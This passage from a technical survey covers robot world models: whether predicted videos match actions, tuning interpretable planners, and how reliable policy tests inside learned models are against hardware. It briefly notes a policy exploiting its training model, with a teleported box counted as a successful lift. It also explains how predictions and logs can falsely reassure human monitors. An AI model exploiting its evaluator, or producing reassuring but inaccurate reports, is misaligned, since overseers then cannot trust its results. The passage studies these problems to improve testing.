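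Adding noise to the predicted images changed the actions by less than 1% and made no substantial difference to success. Reversing the order of the predicted events changed the actions by about 2% on familiar tasks and 13 to 14% under unfamiliar conditions, where it also cut success by 24 to 32%. The predicted future therefore influenced the action mainly through the order of events and hardly at all through the exact content of the images. A viewer who studies the position of a cup in a predicted image may be studying a detail that barely affected the action. The models ran in simulation with only two future steps, and the half-strength noise left part of each image intact, so other systems may depend more on content.

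Some robots act without first generating a picture of the future. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a world action model to predict video but didn't generate the video when the robot ran. On a simulated two-armed benchmark, the model succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% and 91.3% for two versions that generated future video first. Without video prediction during training, success fell to 83.8%. The model took 190 ms per decision and ran over four times as fast as existing models that generate video first. A developer who cares about speed and success on familiar tasks would have little reason to keep a prediction that a person could inspect.

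Generating a predicted future may help robots on unfamiliar tasks. *iWAM* (2026) reports that under familiar conditions Fast-WAM matches a version that generates futures, but falls well behind it on new tasks and in new environments. Tang and colleagues similarly found that access to the predicted future raised success under unfamiliar conditions and slightly lowered it on familiar tasks. But *iWAM* extracts the useful information in a single pass through the network, without generating the future, so it recovers performance without giving people a video to check.

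The table summarises what each type of robot offers at run time.

| Robot | Prediction | Plan | Reason | Internal workings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with measured states | Physical quantities for every candidate | Full sequence of actions | Costs, limits and margins | Readable if the model is an equation, otherwise probes |
| Dreamer policy | Decoded images and rewards, if engineers run them | None | A critic's total | Probes |
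| Dyna-style policy without its model | None | None | A critic's total, if engineers keep it | Probes |
| World action model with video | Video of the next moments | A short batch of actions | Usually none | Probes |
| Model-free policy | None | None, or a short batch of actions | A critic's total, if engineers keep it | Probes |

### Whether the video matches the actions

A world action model can generate a video of events that its actions would not produce. *EVO-WAM* (2026) reports a failed attempt by a policy based on Cosmos 3 to place a blue stapler on a scale. In the generated video, the stapler reached the scale, but it stayed on the table when a simulator replayed the actions generated with that video.

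*EVO-WAM* checks for such mismatches with an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from the video so that engineers can compare them with the policy's actions. In a sample of 700 attempts, vision-language models judged that 197 videos showed a completed task. Replaying the policy's actions in the simulator succeeded for 86% of the 107 videos that also passed the inverse dynamics check and for 47% of the 90 that failed it. Overall, the actions failed for 63 of the 197 videos (32%), though simulator errors may account for some of these failures.

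Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured the match in two other world action models, also in simulation. They let the robot carry out the predicted actions, then compared the predicted future $\hat o$ with what the camera recorded, $o$. Their consistency score is

$$c = \exp\big(-\alpha\, d(o, \hat o)\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared error between the two in compressed form and $\alpha$ is a constant. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0. If an engineer picks one successful and one failed run at random, the successful run has the higher score with a probability of 0.77 for one model and 0.88 for the other. Guessing would give 0.5. These figures cover only tasks on which successful runs had higher scores on average.

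On the remaining tasks, failed runs looked more consistent than successful ones. In one of these tasks, turning on a sink tap, the robot stalled and the model correctly predicted a nearly static scene. Ruan and colleagues call this *background collapse*. Checking only whether the video matches reality would give a stalled robot a good score, so a monitor also has to check for progress.

The score also comes too late to prevent the action it measures. As a substitute, Ruan and colleagues generated eight candidate futures and chose the one closest to the average of the eight. Success rose from 66.6% to 67.3% on one benchmark and from 90.2% to 93.0% on another. The first gain amounts to about eight more successes in 1,200 trials, which could easily be chance. As with an ensemble, this method can't detect an error that all the candidates share.

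NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* reports a similar comparison, using a policy trained on recordings from real arms and tested in a simulator that wasn't part of its training. For the camera on the robot's wrist, the predicted and simulated videos matched to 17.33 decibels, which the paper describes as strong consistency. By the standard formula, this corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 14% of the full brightness range. A viewer can't tell from this figure whether the errors are in the background or in the gap between the gripper and the cup.

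An imperfect predicted video can still help identify the better action. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) reports a test in which a linear probe read the predicted future and ranked alternative actions by their likely success. The average rank correlation with the real results was 0.19, about the same as for a probe that read the real future (0.15). For the model's own value estimate, it was 0.01. All three correlations are low, but the last means that a log giving the value estimate as the reason for choosing an action would have contained almost no information about which action was better.

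### Tuning a readable planner

Banker and Mesbah (2025), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Model-based Control*, propose a middle position. The robot keeps a planner with an explicit model, costs and limits, and model-free learning adjusts it where its results fall short. Banker, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025), in *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies*, write the planner's estimate of the total cost of action $a$ in state $s$ as

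$$Q(s,a) = \min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + V(x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \quad h(x_k, u_k) \le 0, \quad x_0 = s, \quad u_0 = a$$

The planned states are $x_k$ and the planned actions are $u_k$. In a plan log, the model $f$ supplies the predictions, $\ell$ the costs, and $h$ the limits. $V$ estimates the cost of everything after the horizon. A person can read each part separately, as long as each keeps its meaning.

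Banker and colleagues describe two ways of adding model-free learning. In one, only $V$ comes from reinforcement learning, and engineers fix the rest. They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor, where the planner with the learned $V$ reached the target concentration and stayed inside the permitted operating region. A reinforcement learner alone reached the target but left the region immediately, and an ordinary planner stayed inside the region but never reached the target.

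In another approach, learning may change any part of the planner to improve the return. Banker and colleagues let learning adjust the dynamics model in a small simulated system. Over 100 runs, the return approached the best possible value while the model became steadily less accurate. They conclude that the parts of such a planner aren't necessarily interpretable in isolation.

The cart shows how this could mislead an engineer. Suppose its planner has no safety margin, its brake is occasionally weak, and learning may adjust the braking rate in the model. Learning lowers the rate from 2.0 to 1.6 m/s² because this avoids crashes. The cart's log now shows a predicted stopping distance of 31 cm, although the cart usually needs only 25 cm. An engineer might conclude that the brake had worn out, and a monitor that compares predictions with measurements would keep raising false alarms. The value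 labelled "braking rate" now reflects both the brake's strength and the desired caution.

If people will rely on the log, engineers should therefore fit the model to measurements and let learning adjust a separate margin or $V$. *MPCritic* (2025) describes a planner with this modular structure, where engineers can keep some components fixed and modify others by different means.

### Explaining model-free policies

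Model-free policies can also be inspected. *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model* (2024) cites work that replaces the policy network with a short program people can read, or makes the network base its choice on similarity to example situations that people understand. Other work it cites adds an attention mechanism, which shows which parts of an image the network weighted most. A program such as "brake if the distance is less than 0.3 times the square of the speed" is easier to check than a log of 2,000 candidate plans, and it covers every situation at once. But it doesn't predict what will happen, so an engineer still needs a model of the brake to find out whether 0.3 is enough.

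Many robots will probably combine model-based and model-free control. In his Interconnects essay, Lambert describes a system that uses a model-free controller for quick, simple tasks such as picking up a mug, and a model for structured reasoning about the future. A plan log for such a robot would show why it went to the kitchen but not why it squeezed the mug too hard.

### Whether predictions help people foresee failures

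In practice, a person who sees the robot's prediction should be able to tell when the robot is about to fail, but no study seems to have tested whether people can. The closest is *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), in which participants used several types of performance information to judge whether a robot would complete a task. Some preferred data from real tests, while others preferred estimates for the task at hand. Participants also wanted more information about what the robot could do. The study didn't show them predicted videos or plans, and their preferences don't show which information leads to better judgements.

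The models' predictions call for some caution. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that four released robot world models responded weakly to changes in the actions and often predicted something close to success for actions that had failed. In tests on a physical arm, after a model had trained further on successful demonstrations alone, 90% of its predictions for failed attempts looked like successes by an automatic measure. The researchers then altered the actions in those demonstrations, carried out the altered versions to see which failed, and trained the model on the results, after which the share fell to 33%.

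A short calculation shows what these shares could mean for a viewer. Suppose a robot fails in 20% of its attempts and the video always shows success before a successful attempt. If 90% of failures also come with a video of success, the probability of failure after such a video is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.18$$

Watching the video lowered the estimated risk only from 20% to 18%. If the share were 33%, the risk after a reassuring video would be about 8%. That is a more useful reduction, but the risk is still too high for an unattended robot near people.

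A proper study could show all participants the starting scene and the robot's past success rate, and show only half of them the prediction. Both groups would judge the same attempts, many of them failures, and the researchers would count missed failures separately from false alarms. The study could also compare a video with a plan log, because a realistic video might persuade people to trust a robot that they would stop if they saw a margin of 1.75 cm in the log.

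## Testing a robot's policy inside a learned model

Fifty attempts without a failure are weak evidence that a policy will be reliable over thousands of runs, but running a thousand attempts on hardware takes a long time, and someone has to supervise them. Engineers can instead run the policy inside a learned model, where each attempt uses only computing time and collisions cause no damage.

### The procedure

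A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Photograph real scenes and give the images to the model as starting points.
2. Let the policy choose an action, let the model predict the next image, and return that image to the policy until the attempt ends.
3. Have people or a vision-language model judge whether each predicted attempt succeeded.
4. Change the scenes to search for conditions in which the policy fails.
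5. Repeat a sample of the attempts on the real robot.

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the second step as a loop between the policy $\pi$ and the model $M$. In simplified form,

$$a_t = \pi(\hat o_t, \ell), \qquad \hat o_{t+1} \sim M(\hat o_{\le t}, a_t)$$

where $\hat o_t$ is the predicted image and $\ell$ the instruction. Because the policy acts on predicted images, one wrong image can change everything it does afterwards.

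In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) carried out all five steps at Google DeepMind. They adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to a two-armed robot and used it to test saved versions of a policy. Each predicted attempt started from images from four cameras and lasted eight seconds, and people judged the result. To change a scene, the researchers edited the overhead image, for example by adding an unfamiliar toy, and a second version of Veo filled in the other three views.

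They also searched for unsafe behaviour, which is called *red teaming*. They generated scenes containing a hazard and kept those in which neither the image nor the instruction alone showed what was safe. In one predicted video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. They report examples rather than a hit rate, so the experiment shows that such a search can find real hazards, but not what share it finds.

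The strongest safety argument for model-based reinforcement learning is that engineers can test a policy inside the learned model before running it on a robot. For example, they can test how the policy responds to a person's hand by adding one to an image, without putting anyone at risk. Even a mediocre model is useful when it predicts a failure, because engineers can check the prediction carefully on the robot. Predicted successes are harder to use, because they matter only if the model would have shown a failure had there been one.

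### What a pass depends on

Passing a test inside a learned model is good evidence about a policy only if the model correctly predicts what the policy's actions would cause, including when those actions are wrong. The judge must also be able to recognise a failure in the video, and the test scenes must cover the conditions the robot will meet. For example, the braking cart would pass every test in a model fitted on dry floors and still fail on a wet floor.

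The test also needs a model that the policy has not learned to exploit. For example, a test in the video model that Amigo and colleagues used for training would have counted the teleported box as a successful lift.

### Success rates in the model and on hardware

Most teams check a model by testing several policies both in it and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. They usually report the Pearson correlation $r$, which is 1 if the two sets of rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Many also report the *mean maximum rank violation*:

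$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Swapping two policies that succeed in 70% and 71% of real attempts therefore counts as a much smaller error than swapping two that succeed in 30% and 70%.

Gao and colleagues used DreamDojo to test saved versions of a policy that packs fruit into a bag, with each attempt lasting about 80 seconds. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) covers six general-purpose policies from a public ranking. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a model trained on a robot's unsupervised play, and *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a model that combines vision with touch.

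| Study | Policies | Real attempts | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Eight versions of one policy, five tasks | 80 scene-and-instruction pairs per version; over 1,600 attempts in all | Strong in familiar scenes; 0.86 across kinds of scene change for one version |
| Gao and colleagues | Versions of one policy, one task | 20 scenes per version | 0.995 |
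| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies | 90 per policy | 0.983 |
| *PlayWorld* | Policies with a wide range of success rates | 20 per policy | 0.877 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Three policies, four tasks | Three batches of 20 per policy and task | 0.885, averaged over tasks |

These correlations are high enough for such models to be useful for choosing between policies, but several of the correlations are based on little data. If a policy succeeds half the time, 20 real attempts give its success rate only to within about 22 percentage points either way. The correlation of 0.86 comes from only four kinds of scene change, and with four points, unrelated numbers would have a correlation that high about 7% of the time. The model in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* was given the policies' recorded actions, so the policies never had to react to its predicted images.

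Predicted success rates can also be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. Gao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.995 even though DreamDojo tends to overstate success. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found the same tendency in both models it compared, based on only five real attempts per policy and task. *MiraBench* (2026) tested 12 model configurations on actions that should fail and calls the tendency widespread. Larger models were not reliably better at predicting failures, and good-looking video was a weak sign that a model had followed the actions.

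A learned model can also underestimate a policy's success. Choromanski and colleagues found that predicted success was lower than real success. *PrimeSim* (2026), which used a physics simulator as its reference, reports that a comparison model underestimated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 points, while *PrimeSim*'s own model was off by 2.8 points on average. Because the error varies between models, an engineer can't correct a new one by subtracting a standard amount.

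Overestimating a policy's success is more dangerous than underestimating it, and probably happens because the training data contains few failures. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the baseline model predicted completed tasks after failed grasps, most noticeably for weak policies. Further training with counterfactual examples cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, again measured against a simulator.

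### How a test can give false reassurance

Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 100 real trials. The model shows half of those failures as successes and gets every real success right. If $f$ is the real failure rate and $h$ is the share of failures that the model hides, the test reports

$$f_{\text{model}} = (1-h)\,f = 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.10$$

A company that accepts failure rates up to 15% would approve this policy. Over 10,000 deliveries, it would then have 2,000 failures instead of the 1,000 it expected.

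More predicted attempts would narrow the 95% confidence interval without correcting the estimate. The interval runs from about 5% to 18% after 100 attempts and from 9.4% to 10.6% after 10,000.

The correlation would not expose the problem either. If the model hides half of every policy's failures, a real success rate $S$ becomes

$$S_{\text{model}} = S + h(1-S) = 0.5 + 0.5\,S$$

Policies that succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of real attempts score 60%, 75% and 90% in the model. These points lie on a straight line in the right order, so the correlation is 1 and the rank violation is 0.

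A learned model can give the correct failure rate and still mislead engineers about how the robot fails. Suppose the robot would fail in 20 of 100 trials, but the model shows only 10 of those failures and wrongly shows 10 of the 80 successes as failures. The measured failure rate is 20%, which is correct, but half of the failures that engineers study would never happen on the robot.

Engineers can estimate $h$ by replaying failed real attempts in the model. If the model shows 10 out of 20 as successes, dividing the reported failure rate of 10% by $1 - 0.5$ gives the true rate of 20%. But with only 20 failures, the 95% interval for $h$ runs from 27% to 73%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, even before counting the uncertainty in the 10% itself.

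Engineers should also repeat some predicted successes on the robot, because repeating only predicted failures can reveal false alarms but not missed failures. In the example, 10 of the 90 predicted successes are actually failures. If each repeat has a one-in-nine chance of failing, there is still about a 9% chance that 20 repeats will show no failures.

### WorldOracle

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, compared models' predictions with recordings of individual real attempts. They gave each model the first image of a recording and the actions that followed, then checked whether the predicted video matched what had happened. Because both use the same actions, the policy can't cause a mismatch by reacting differently. A perfect model might still score below 100, because the same actions can lead to different results on a real robot.

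The test set contains 335 recordings of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring coloured water and opening or closing drawers, and lasts almost ten hours in total. In 175 recordings, people operated one of two robots, the AgiBot G2 or the YAM. In another 100, people used their own hands, and in the other 60, a policy controlled the G2. The recordings made by people last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, about 40% of which failed.

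The researchers scored the physical outcome at the end of each attempt. A vision-language model, GPT-5.5, listed facts visible in the real image, such as which fruit was in which basket, and then judged whether each fact also held in the predicted image. For a recording with $N$ attempts, the score is

$$S_{\text{phys}} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{J_n}\sum_{j=1}^{J_n} y_{n,j}$$

where $J_n$ is the number of facts for attempt $n$, and $y_{n,j}$ is 1 if fact $j$ holds in the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A separate score for *spatial alignment* measures whether the arms and objects stay in the right places throughout the video. Two further scores cover how closely the arms and objects match in appearance and whether the robot's motion is right in every camera view.

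Before the test, the researchers trained five models further on 30 hours of G2 recordings, in which around 20% of the attempts failed or were poor. The table gives these models' scores on the G2 recordings made by people. The researchers tested the other two of the seven only on the recordings of human hands.

| Model | Physical outcome, first 30 s | Physical outcome, full recording | Spatial alignment, first 30 s | Spatial alignment, full recording |
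|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |

The best model predicted where the robot and objects would be better than it predicted what the robot would achieve, scoring 73 for spatial alignment and 60 for physical outcomes. In one example, the predicted arm moved almost correctly, but a drawer that the real robot had closed stayed open in the prediction. All the models predicted the arm more accurately than the objects. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89 for arm alignment and 45 for object alignment.

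Every model also got worse over the full recording, as expected when errors compound. DreamDojo's spatial score fell by two thirds. A good result over eight or 30 seconds is therefore weak evidence about a two-minute task.

Some facts that count toward the physical score, such as the position of a fruit that nobody touched, are easy to predict, so a score of 60 doesn't mean the model got 60% of attempts right. Duan and colleagues checked the score by replacing the final image of an attempt with one from before the outcome. The score fell by 68% on average, so the wrong image still got about a third of the points. In a study with 119 participants, the four measures agreed with people's preferences between two predictions in 88% to 93% of comparisons.

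The bias towards success appears here too. In one recording, the real gripper misses a fruit, but the predicted video shows the gripper holding it. The researchers give examples of this bias but don't report how often the models predicted success when the real robot failed, so an engineer can't get a value of $h$ from their results.

The researchers also warn against reading too much into the ranking, because the models differ in architecture, memory and earlier training. GE-Sim 2.0 receives the arm's path drawn onto the image, which may explain its lead, but it had also trained on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the G2. On the YAM robot, its lead in the combined score shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8. Scores also can't be compared across the two robots and human hands, because the models had different amounts of suitable training data. On the 60 recordings of a policy, IRASim scored higher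 than GE-Sim 2.0 for physical outcomes (62 against 57), but each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Several of the researchers, including DreamDojo's first author, work for NVIDIA, which developed Cosmos 3.

### When the model shows the wrong failures

WorldOracle replays recorded actions, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy reacts to a model's mistakes. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in seven models. Their main experiment ran each of five policies 50 times on each of 20 two-armed tasks. They compared the models with a physics simulator instead of a real robot, so they could rerun the same starting scenes and see how much the results vary by chance.

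Across the five policies, success rates from two simulator runs had an average correlation of 0.94. Success rates from the best learned model had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's, and the other six models ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. The learned models' correlations are far below those in hardware studies, probably because those studies compared policies of very different quality or used models fitted closely to one task.

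The models were even worse at showing where a policy fails. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator attempts and failed while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the placing when the main weakness was the grasp. Across all tasks, the correlation between the models and the simulator for the stage of failure was at most 0.10, compared with 0.90 between simulator runs.

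Finally, the researchers looked for small scene changes that sharply reduce success. For one policy, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut success in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Of the seven learned models, four predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of just 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes and all seven models, 95% of predictions understated the size of the change. The researchers had picked pairs with large changes, so a model that ignored the scene would also have understated them. The figure is therefore evidence that the models are insensitive to scene changes, not that they are optimistic in general. This insensitivity is a serious fault in a test meant to find the conditions in which a robot becomes dangerous.

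### The comparison that benchmarks leave out

Even an accurate test of one policy doesn't show whether robots that predict are better than robots that don't. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks published since 2017 to see which could be used to compare policies that use a world model with *vision-language-action* policies, which go directly from images and an instruction to an action.

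Of the 160 benchmarks, 113 run a policy and count successes, and 43 score predictions without carrying out any action. Only four turn predictions into actions and score the result. Eleven benchmarks (7%) explicitly compare the two kinds of policy under the same rules, and another 11 do so partly. The other 138 accept any policy without making the comparison.

Those 138 benchmarks don't prevent a comparison, since a team could run both kinds of policy on one of them. But if separate teams submit the results, differences in training data or model size may matter more than prediction does. Jena and colleagues want benchmarks to report the gain over a matched direct policy on the same tasks:

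$$\text{gain} = S_{\text{predictive}} - S_{\text{direct}}$$

They conclude that it is not yet known whether world models help. To measure safety, a benchmark would also have to count harmful failures. Two policies that both succeed in 80% of attempts are not equally safe if one stops when it fails and the other breaks a cup.

### A checklist for tests in a learned model

Someone who has to judge such a test can ask:

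1. Did the policy react to the model's images, or did the researchers replay recorded actions?
2. Did they run the same policies on a real robot, and how many times?
3. Do the failure rates agree in size as well as in order?
4. What share of real failures does the model show as successes?
5. Do policies fail at the same stage and for the same reason in the model as on the robot?
6. Do the predicted attempts last as long as the real job?
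7. Do the test scenes include the floors, loads and objects that the robot will meet, and did the model's training data include them?
8. Did the policy train in the same model that now tests it?
9. Who or what judged the videos, and how often did those judgements match the real outcome?
10. Did the engineers repeat predicted successes on the robot, as well as predicted failures?
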